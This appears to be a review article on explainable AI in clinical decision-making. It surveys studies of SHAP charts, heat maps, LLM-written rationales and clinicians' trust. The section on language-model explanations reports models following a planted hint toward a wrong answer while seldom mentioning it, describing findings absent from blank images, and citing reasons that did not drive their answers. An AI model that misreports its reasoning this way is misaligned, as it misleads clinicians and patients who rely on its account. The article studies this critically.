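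Another difficulty is that the researchers had adjusted the insulin study's correct explanations to fit medical knowledge. The explanation method resembles SHAP but also scores pairs of inputs, and He and colleagues added penalties for results that doctors would find unreasonable. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, but the adjusted one counted it as a reason to raise the dose.

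The adjusted explanation makes more medical sense, but it is faithful only if it describes how the model used those inputs. If the model had treated rising glucose as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation would have exposed a dangerous error, and the adjusted one would have hidden it. Specialists agreed much more with the adjusted explanations, whose top ten items included 80.6% of the inputs they considered most influential, up from 58.6%. Their agreement shows that the explanations resemble medical reasoning, but not whether they describe how the model made its predictions.

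### Mixed results across studies

Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026). Thirteen of the studies tested whether explanations affected performance, usually measured as accuracy. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six, including the *JAMA* trial, and made it worse in two.

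A count like this gives a study of 30 people the same weight as one of 457. It also groups together all the studies that found "no significant effect", although some may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. In three studies, explanations did more damage than plain predictions when the AI was wrong. Two of those three are among the five with positive results, so a positive result doesn't necessarily show that explanations protect against error. If the AI is usually right, clinicians can gain more from accepting its correct advice than they lose from accepting its mistakes, as with the persuasive display in the example.

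Jackson and colleagues found similar disagreement about trust. Explanations increased trust or related attitudes in four of ten studies, lowered them in three and made no difference in three. A fall in trust can be a good result, as in two of the studies, where clinicians trusted the AI less when it gave explanations for incorrect advice. The reviewers therefore recommend that researchers measure whether clinicians trust the AI when trust is warranted, rather than try to raise trust in general. They also recommend measuring attitudes, actions and performance together, which only five of the 45 studies did. Otherwise, researchers may see that accuracy didn't improve without knowing whether clinicians ignored good advice or accepted bad advice.

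The type of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. Two studies in the review compared explanations of an individual prediction (local explanations) with information about the model's design and overall performance (global explanations). With local explanations, clinicians performed better in the first study and agreed with the AI more often in the second. But the first study was also one of the three in which explanations made wrong advice more harmful. Local explanations may be more convincing because they refer to the patient on the screen, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

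Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They suggest that similar cases, prototypes and named medical features may improve decisions more than heat maps and other attributions, which they link mainly to better opinions of the AI. The dermatologists' results fit this pattern. The sonographers' results are less clear, and neither experiment included a heat map alone for comparison. Differences between studies could come from the task, the AI's accuracy or the participants. Two of the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues compared different kinds of local explanation directly and found no difference in performance.

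### Small samples and simulated models

Ud Din and colleagues judged only 8 of the 51 studies they reviewed to have a low risk of bias. They scored each study on five points of method, but rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk and any with 10 to 19 as moderate risk at best. The reviewers call these limits somewhat arbitrary, but the reasoning is sound, because a few people's opinions or habits can decide the result of a small study.

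In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. With so many images, the study measured these radiologists' performance precisely, but it provides little evidence of how others would perform. The three radiologists had also already seen every image once, so they might have been faster and more accurate the second time even without heat maps.

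Even large studies can miss effects if each clinician sees few cases in which the AI is wrong. If an AI is wrong in 20% of cases and a doctor reads 16 images, about three will come with wrong advice. A display that helped the doctor catch one more of those errors would raise overall accuracy by about six percentage points, but the researchers would have only three decisions per doctor from which to detect it. In the *JAMA* trial, each clinician saw three patients with biased ratings, which is one reason the confidence interval around the heat maps' effect was wide despite the 457 participants.

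Some researchers write the wrong advice themselves to get enough of it. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, 12 of which simulated the AI in this way. Simulation lets researchers decide exactly how often the advice is wrong and show the same advice with and without an explanation. But they also have to invent the errors and often the explanations that go with them. An invented error, such as a heat map on the wrong side of the chest, may be more obvious than a real one, or its explanation may be more polished than any real method would produce. Either difference could change how many clinicians notice the error.

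The biased models in the *JAMA* trial were real networks, but the researchers had trained them to fail in a particular way. An ordinary model's errors are more varied, and some would not show in a heat map, because a network can use the correct area of an image and still misclassify what is there. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one tracked how clinicians' use of the AI changed over time. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so the results mostly describe how people react to an unfamiliar system before they have had a chance to learn when it is wrong.

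## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Anyone with access to a model can check a SHAP value by recalculating it, but a written rationale can't be checked this way because no formula defines what the right words would be. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that asking a language model to explain itself cannot guarantee a faithful explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) stresses that even a medically correct rationale can be unfaithful if the model reached its answer in some other way.

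### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

If a finding was a model's reason for an answer, removing it from the question should often change the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested this with six language models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model answered a question and listed five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time and asked the question again.

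One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that she would have a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits a genetic condition called DiGeorge syndrome. It listed her facial features and heart defect as reasons. Its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect from the question, but not when they removed the facial features.

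Across all models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The figure was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones.

The other reasons the models gave may still have been real. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) typical of a heart attack, and a high level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A doctor could diagnose a heart attack from any two of these, so removing one would not change the diagnosis, even though all three were real reasons. Easy questions probably contain more overlapping clues, which may be part of why correct answers scored lower. The test also favours models that give inconsistent answers, because some of those answers will change whatever the researchers remove. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores where a model's answers varied more between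 repeated runs.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Removing one step of the reasoning changed the answer about 10% of the time, but overlapping clues could explain this result too.

In another test, which avoids that problem, they added a hint to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. The hint must therefore have caused most of these wrong answers. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

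A similar problem could arise in a clinic if a doctor's question to a language model names the suspected diagnosis. The model might repeat that diagnosis and give medical reasons for it, and the doctor could mistake this for an independent opinion. The developers have since released newer models, which may be less influenced by hints or may disclose more often that they used one.

### Findings that are not in the image

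A model's explanation of an image can also describe things that are not in the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested models on Italian clinical questions after replacing the images with blank ones. For a question about a heart attack that should have been visible on an ECG, several models confidently described ECG abnormalities even though the image was blank. When given the same question with different images, models sometimes gave the same answer but supported it with contradictory descriptions. This suggests that the models chose an answer from the wording of the question and then wrote a description to fit.

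*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The researchers erased the lesion from each image, left the rest of the image and the question unchanged, and found that the models' answers persisted. They also made edited control images to check whether the models were reacting to traces of the editing.

A model can also give a wrong reason for a correct answer. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell typical from atypical anatomy in images. When they correctly called an image atypical, most models usually failed to name the actual abnormality. Most also called the majority of typical images atypical, so many of their correct answers may have come from a tendency to answer "atypical".

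A false description could be useful, because a radiologist who looks for the finding and doesn't see it has a reason to doubt the answer. Experiments can test whether people check descriptions this way.

### Lay people and primary care physicians judging skin images

The largest such experiment was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and is detailed in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In one part, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were melanomas. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Each participant saw 12 images. The AI was right on exactly 10 of the images shown to each member of the public, and on an average of 9.5 of those shown to each physician.

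Each participant saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale. A neural network made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the network's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain that diagnosis. The rationales were therefore arguments for the diagnosis and could not describe how the network had reached it.

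Without AI, the public was right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell after they saw the AI's advice.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written rationales made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, like the persuasive display in the earlier invented example. Neither difference from the diagnosis alone was significant on its own, but the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with the rationale (p = 0.03). Rationales still produced the largest overall gain (7.7 points, against 4.8 for the diagnosis alone) because the AI was right on 10 of 12 images. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, rationales would do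 worse than the diagnosis alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis, and the researchers classed those with low ratings as low quality, but they did not vary vagueness itself. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, the public gained about 11 points more from a written rationale than from a heat map, and about 9 more than from similar images, so even poor text was persuasive. When the AI was wrong, people's confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy with written rationales than with the other displays, and Zewe reports that they were more confident in their wrong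 answers.

The rationales sometimes cited a sign of disease that was unclear or only partly present, but they rarely cited one that was absent. For one harmless but unusual mole that the network had classified as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person who saw some asymmetry in the mole could think they had confirmed the diagnosis.

### Why the physicians' result is less certain

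The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. They had a photograph and no medical history, and many of the diseases were hard to recognise. The table shows their gains in percentage points, adjusted for differences between participants.

| Display | First diagnosis right | One of three diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
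| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Physicians' first diagnoses improved most with the AI's diagnosis alone, which news reports emphasised, but the 8.1-point difference from the written rationale was not significant (95% confidence interval for the rationale's effect −20.7 to 4.4). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same improvements for the published version, 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and 17.7 with the rationale, and also notes that the difference is not significant. When the researchers counted all three of a physician's diagnoses, heat maps had a slight advantage. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that written rationales made physicians more accurate, but it doesn't establish that they did harm.

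Wrong advice hardly changed physicians' accuracy with any display, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. However, the physicians were right about only one image in nine, so they had very few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Better evidence of the physicians' resilience is that they relied on the AI less than did 320 medical students who performed the same task.

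Written rationales did appear to help physicians in one way, by giving them a better sense of when they might be wrong. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In half of the conditions, participants decided before seeing it, while in the other half they saw it first and later reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on images that the AI got right. Among physicians given written rationales, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first.

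The 19-point figure represents only three or four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions. The measure also counts physicians who could not diagnose the images that the AI got wrong, even if they had not followed the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu describing "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw the rationale first. The published abstract, on a Stanford University page, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which is closer to what the data support.

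### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

An experiment published a few months earlier in *npj Digital Medicine* had seemed to show the opposite. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing each diagnosis without a list of options.

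A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others saw one of three GPT-4 outputs: a standard answer (24 radiologists), five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23). The table gives ranges for how often radiologists followed the advice because the researchers reported correct and incorrect explanations separately.

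| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those with the standard answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the five diagnoses (3.2 to 16.3). GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, so the control group must have averaged below about 68%.

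Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, which may have made radiologists less likely to consider diagnoses that were not on it. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the standard answer. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which would be unexpected if they were checking each step.

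Part of the gain came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, one more than with the standard prompt. If nine in ten radiologists follow a correct diagnosis, one more correct case could raise their average accuracy by as much as 4.5 percentage points.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the output's format from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, participants still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the other two outputs. They then looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in all three formats. Participants' accuracy in these cases was 89.6% with the standard answer, 95.8% with the list of five diagnoses and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues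 point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI made the most difference. It is still the most direct test of the text itself, and participants did no better with step-by-step reasoning than with a list.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, partly because they used different comparisons. In the skin experiment, some physicians saw only a diagnosis, with no accompanying text. In the radiology experiment, the standard answer shown to radiologists averaged 63 words and often included reasons. One published example cited a mass in the patient's eye and others in her liver as evidence of cancer that had spread. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words. The radiology experiment therefore mainly compared a short rationale with a long one, and cannot show whether a rationale is better than none.

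Both estimates are also imprecise. The skin experiment is consistent with effects from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, and the radiology experiment is consistent with gains from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so a true benefit of two or three points would fit both.

If the difference is real, expertise could explain some of it. Lay people were the most easily misled, primary care physicians less so, and the radiologists were working in their own specialty. But each group had a different task, which could also have produced this pattern.

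The explanations shown to radiologists may also have been easier to check. Much of the evidence was in the written case, so a radiologist could compare a sentence about liver masses with the case description as well as the scan. A physician who reads that a rash has a certain texture has to judge the texture from the photograph, a skill they lack. The melanoma display that Chanda and colleagues tested on dermatologists addressed this problem by marking each named feature on the image.

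Finally, the radiologists saw GPT-4's explanations of its own diagnoses, whereas GPT-4V's explanations had to support whatever diagnosis the other network had produced. An explanation written to support another model's diagnosis may show fewer signs of doubt when that diagnosis is wrong, but neither team tested this. A better experiment would give doctors in the same specialty identical diagnoses with no explanation, a short one or a long one.

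### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Some systems cite published sources that a doctor can read. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested one called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

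The informative cases are again those where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Nearly all of them were fully trained, so expertise does not fully protect against a persuasive display.

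The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sources, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been more willing to say a source supported it, although the researchers told them to judge the two separately. Trusting a supporting source was usually sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others.

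## Interviews, surveys and observation of systems in use

Physicians generally say they want explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that 88% of 170 physicians in a survey by Diprose and colleagues preferred explainable AI to AI without explanations. The survey described a hypothetical machine-learning calculator that estimated a patient's risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lungs. Physicians saw the risk presented in different ways, including with two model-agnostic explanations, alongside a recommendation such as discharging the patient. According to *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, the researchers used what physicians said they would do as a proxy for trust.

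Physicians who said they understood the output better and felt more able to explain it to a patient also tended to say they trusted it more. But these answers came from the same questionnaire, and physicians who already liked such tools might have given high ratings throughout. Physicians can also act differently on a shift than they say they would for an imaginary patient.

The survey did not ask whether physicians would give up accuracy to get an explanation. Suppose one calculator is wrong for 8 patients in 100 and gives no reasons, and another gives reasons but is wrong for 12. A physician who prefers explainable AI in general might still choose the first. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries of members of the public that did weigh accuracy against explainability. Their views differed starkly from the physicians', perhaps partly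 because the physicians were not asked to make that trade-off. Another possible reason is that doctors are accountable for their decisions and may have to justify a recommendation to a patient, whereas patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement.

Clinicians and AI experts can also mean different things by "explainable". Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use a prediction and act on it within their usual work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. A SHAP chart shows what influenced the prediction, but not how often the model is right or what to do next. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a system's errors.

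### Which explanations clinicians prefer

When clinicians compare several kinds of explanation, they usually prefer feature attribution. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each saw the same patient's predicted risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, which a model calculated from seven blood measurements. The researchers explained the prediction with a SHAP feature-attribution chart, a table of counterfactuals, and an if-then rule listing conditions that were enough to produce the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mainly because they could take in the coloured bars quickly.

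Seven participants were somewhat confused by SHAP values at first, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". A short explanation from the interviewer usually cleared up the confusion, but a doctor on a ward may have nobody to ask. Several participants also wanted the chart to include normal ranges, which is sensible because SHAP compares a patient with the average patient in the data, who may be far from healthy.

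More worryingly, some participants read the counterfactuals as a sequence of steps rather than as separate alternatives, and six said that counterfactuals could help them work out a treatment. But a change that lowers the predicted risk may not help the patient, and Haas and colleagues warn that the counterfactuals were not clinically validated treatment recommendations.

Nine participants also responded favourably when the interviewers asked what the SHAP chart showed about the prediction's accuracy, although SHAP values don't measure accuracy. The label also had a possible weakness that the chart couldn't have shown. It depended partly on doctors' decisions, because the researchers had used treatment with furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, to confirm which past patients had decompensated.

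*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among 39 US nurses and physicians. The model predicted whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. After each explanation, participants rated from −2 to +2 whether it had increased their trust in the model. Ratings averaged 0.54 for feature attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Nearly half wanted to see more than one kind of explanation together, but most wanted each to be short.

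Clinicians do not always prefer attribution. Bergomi and colleagues asked ten Italian doctors to compare SHAP with a small decision tree and a Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on one another. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of cases, but emergency doctors chose it in only 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors follow in their heads. The Bayesian network got the lowest ratings for understandability and actionability (how much an explanation helps a doctor reach a decision), even though it was the only one of the three that came from an interpretable model. The doctors had watched a training video, but it may not have taught them enough to read the network.

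In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians and found that a short list of importance scores could seem too simple to believe. Clinicians also worried about taking responsibility for decisions even if they trusted the AI enough to follow it. The researchers recruited them through personal networks and acknowledge that people with strong opinions about explanations were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

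Favourable ratings are easy to obtain from a small group. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report that combined SHAP values with text from a language model "increases trust" in a system that classifies heartbeats. The cardiologists rated the examples shown in the paper. Their answers don't show whether they would have trusted the report less if the classification had been wrong.

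### Explanations that match what clinicians already think

Clinicians often judge an explanation by whether it agrees with them. Ten participants in the German interviews said that the SHAP chart matched their own assessment of the patient. One of them, a cardiologist, was pleased that the most important input was NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, because that would have been their own guess.

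In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark tried out a model that used patients' questionnaires to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder or a phobia. They liked seeing the evidence for and against each option because it resembled their own reasoning. They also valued a plot of the model's uncertainty, since they expected some cases to be ambiguous. But they would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk.

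It is reasonable for clinicians to check a prediction against medical knowledge, but this can turn into confirmation bias, favouring evidence that fits an existing belief. Kelly and colleagues cite this as one of the risks that Wysocki and colleagues identified in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*. Wysocki and colleagues found that explanations helped clinicians make sense of ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff, but took effort to use and could encourage over-reliance when their limits were unclear. The participants worked with invented patients, and some rushed through the questionnaire.

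A doctor who trusts only familiar explanations will find an explanation convincing when the model makes the same mistake as the doctor, and may think it wrong when the model has detected something the doctor missed. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia project, for example, was a useful warning because it contradicted what the developers expected.

### Conflicting explanations of a correct alert

Krishna and colleagues showed that different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) tested how much this bothers clinicians by interviewing seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, using a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead.

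For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the three main reasons for the alert according to two methods. For the first patient, one method's top reason was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's own alarm, while the other method did not list that sign. For the second patient, both methods listed the correct sign but ranked it differently.

The conflicts between the two explanation methods did not much concern the clinicians, as long as the alert was accurate. One senior nurse would take any alert seriously and find out what was wrong with the patient, even if the explanation was poor. A senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. This attitude makes sense if the alert's only purpose is to send someone to the bedside. It would be riskier if staff used the explanation to choose a test or treatment, because one method might direct them to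 the patient's breathing and the other to blood pressure.

Both alerts in the exercise were correct, so Rahman and colleagues can't show whether clinicians would tolerate conflicting explanations of a false alert, or whether the conflict would help them recognise that the alert was false. On a ward, a doctor has to decide how to respond before knowing whether an alert is correct, and conflicting explanations might be one of the few signs that something is wrong.

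The clinicians also expressed more doubt in the interviews than the main conclusion suggests. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said that conflicting explanations could still lead to the same decision. Another three warned that ambiguous reasons could confuse them. These figures count only the clinicians who raised each point, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

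Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first encounter a system and less as they gain experience with it. This is plausible, but it is mainly a forecast of how clinicians would behave, because none of the 14 participants was using an AI-based decision tool at work and the researchers did not follow them over time.

### What clinicians did with the explanations they rated

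Some studies measured behaviour as well as opinions, and the two did not always match. Each of the Italian doctors rated explanations for ten Covid-19 patients, five of whom the model had classified wrongly. On average, the doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions. They must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions (72%), even if they accepted every correct one.

The two doctors who described themselves as sceptical of AI each agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80%. Two doctors also talked through their reasoning as they worked. Both generally spent enough time on the wrongly classified patients, yet each agreed with nine of the ten predictions, including at least four of the five wrong ones. They spent the least time on SHAP, about 17 seconds per patient compared with more than 30 for the decision tree, and may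 have been fast because they were not checking the explanation closely.

These figures probably exaggerate how uncritical the doctors were. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision to admit the patient or send them home, and many of these patients were borderline. The doctors also saw the correct predictions first, which could have built up their trust. Bergomi and colleagues did not record what the doctors thought before seeing the predictions or how often they would have agreed without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the high rate of agreement.

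Brown and colleagues measured behaviour differently. They asked participants to list the five findings that best showed a patient was at high risk, and let them change the list after each explanation. On average, participants changed the rank of less than one finding per explanation: 0.81 after feature attribution, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals. Feature attribution, which had the most influence, also had the best ratings.

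It is also unclear whether the changes were improvements, because there was no correct ranking to compare them with. All five patients were high-risk, and a clinician on the research team had checked that they looked high-risk. The study therefore can't show whether the explanations would also have increased trust in a wrong prediction.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' decisions, opinions and use of the screen together. Their system, AICare, is in daily use at the participating Chinese hospitals. It plots how a patient's risk has changed between visits, lists the main risk factors, compares the patient with others and adds a recommendation written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics assessed five recorded cases with AICare and five without it.

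The clinicians were more confident and found the work less demanding when they used AICare. Accuracy figures are available only for the eight kidney specialists at one hospital, who each judged whether patients were at high or low risk of an outcome such as death within a year. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Correct without AICare | Correct with AICare |
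|---|---|---|
| All eight | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Five senior clinicians | 14 of 25 (56%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Three junior clinicians | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the overall gain was only four correct decisions. The clinicians also had either the whole system or none of it, so the study can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

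Zhu and colleagues analysed screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians using an explanation of a model's predictions. Senior clinicians moved the pointer over individual dates on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for junior ones. They also looked further down the list of risk factors and switched more often between the patient's history and current state. The researchers interpreted this as senior clinicians testing the model's logic, while junior ones used the display to organise their own thinking.

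The junior clinicians had nonetheless rated AICare's features as more useful, at 85 out of 100 compared with the senior clinicians' 76, so higher ratings did not go with closer inspection. But the recordings included only three junior clinicians, and one person's habits could account for much of the difference. The recordings also can't show why someone moved the pointer. A senior clinician might have been checking the model or struggling to read the chart, which several participants called messy or overwhelming.

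### Warning scores that nobody mentioned

Asking clinicians about a prediction can draw their attention to it. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024), 12 clinicians reviewed simulated patient records resembling sepsis cases. Each record included an early warning score for the risk of deterioration. The clinicians based their first assessments on the ordinary clinical data and did not mention the score. After the interviewers asked about it, they began to discuss it in later cases.

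They were also unsure how to interpret or apply the score, and wanted to know how its developers had built and tested it. They thought it would be most useful in a list of many patients, where it could help them decide whom to see first. Clinicians who don't look at a score can't misread it or benefit from it, and an explanation won't help if they ignore that too.

In most interviews about explanations, researchers show clinicians an explanation and ask for their opinion. This is a good way to find out whether the wording is confusing, but not whether anyone would look at the explanation during a shift. Only two of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, so accounts from people who already use a system are especially valuable.

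### Sepsis Watch, which gives no reasons

Many systems in use offer no explanation. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used. Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, provides none. Every hour, it estimates how likely each emergency patient is to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. Specially trained nurses see the patients on a tablet as coloured cards, with red for high risk. They check the records of high-risk patients and phone the emergency doctor.

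*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight nurses and seven emergency doctors, which began four months after a sepsis prediction system was introduced. Doctors sometimes asked the nurses why a patient was high-risk, and the nurses did not know. Some doctors seem to have mistaken the forecast for a diagnosis. They objected that the patient did not look septic or had stable vital signs, although the system was meant to identify patients before they became unstable.

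Without an explanation, users formed their own theories of how the model worked. One doctor noticed that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after every order for a blood culture, and concluded that the model gave cultures a lot of weight. If so, the alert partly reflected the doctor's suspicion of infection, as happened with the first Epic model. But doctors order cultures for patients who already look ill, so the model could have been responding to other signs of illness. An accurate feature attribution could have helped to show which was true.

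The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the doctors did. They had received figures on its success, and three of the eight nurses had helped to develop it, compared with one of the seven doctors. One doctor recalled two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Doctors wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the system had caught, which would be evidence of how well it performs rather than how it reaches its predictions.

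Doctors who did not believe an alert still reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner, so a prediction could affect care even when a doctor rejected it. The nurses were uncomfortable about calling when the record contained little information, and sometimes waited for more results, which used up some of the warning time the model provided. Sandhu relied on what people remembered and chose to report, so the interviews can't show how often any of this happened or whether patients benefited.

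### TREWS, which gives reasons that few had time to study

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which warns of sepsis, has a page that lists the measurements the model used and puts a star beside the most important ones. The software chooses the stars by replacing each of the patient's values with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changes. Users see no numbers, so they can't mistake a share of the prediction for a percentage, but they also can't tell whether a starred measurement raised the risk a little or a lot.

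*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed US hospital. None fully understood the model. Some believed it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done, but it had learned combinations of risk factors from past patients. They still found it useful, and did not think knowing the reasons for an individual alert would change their decisions. They had little time to explore features such as the stars.

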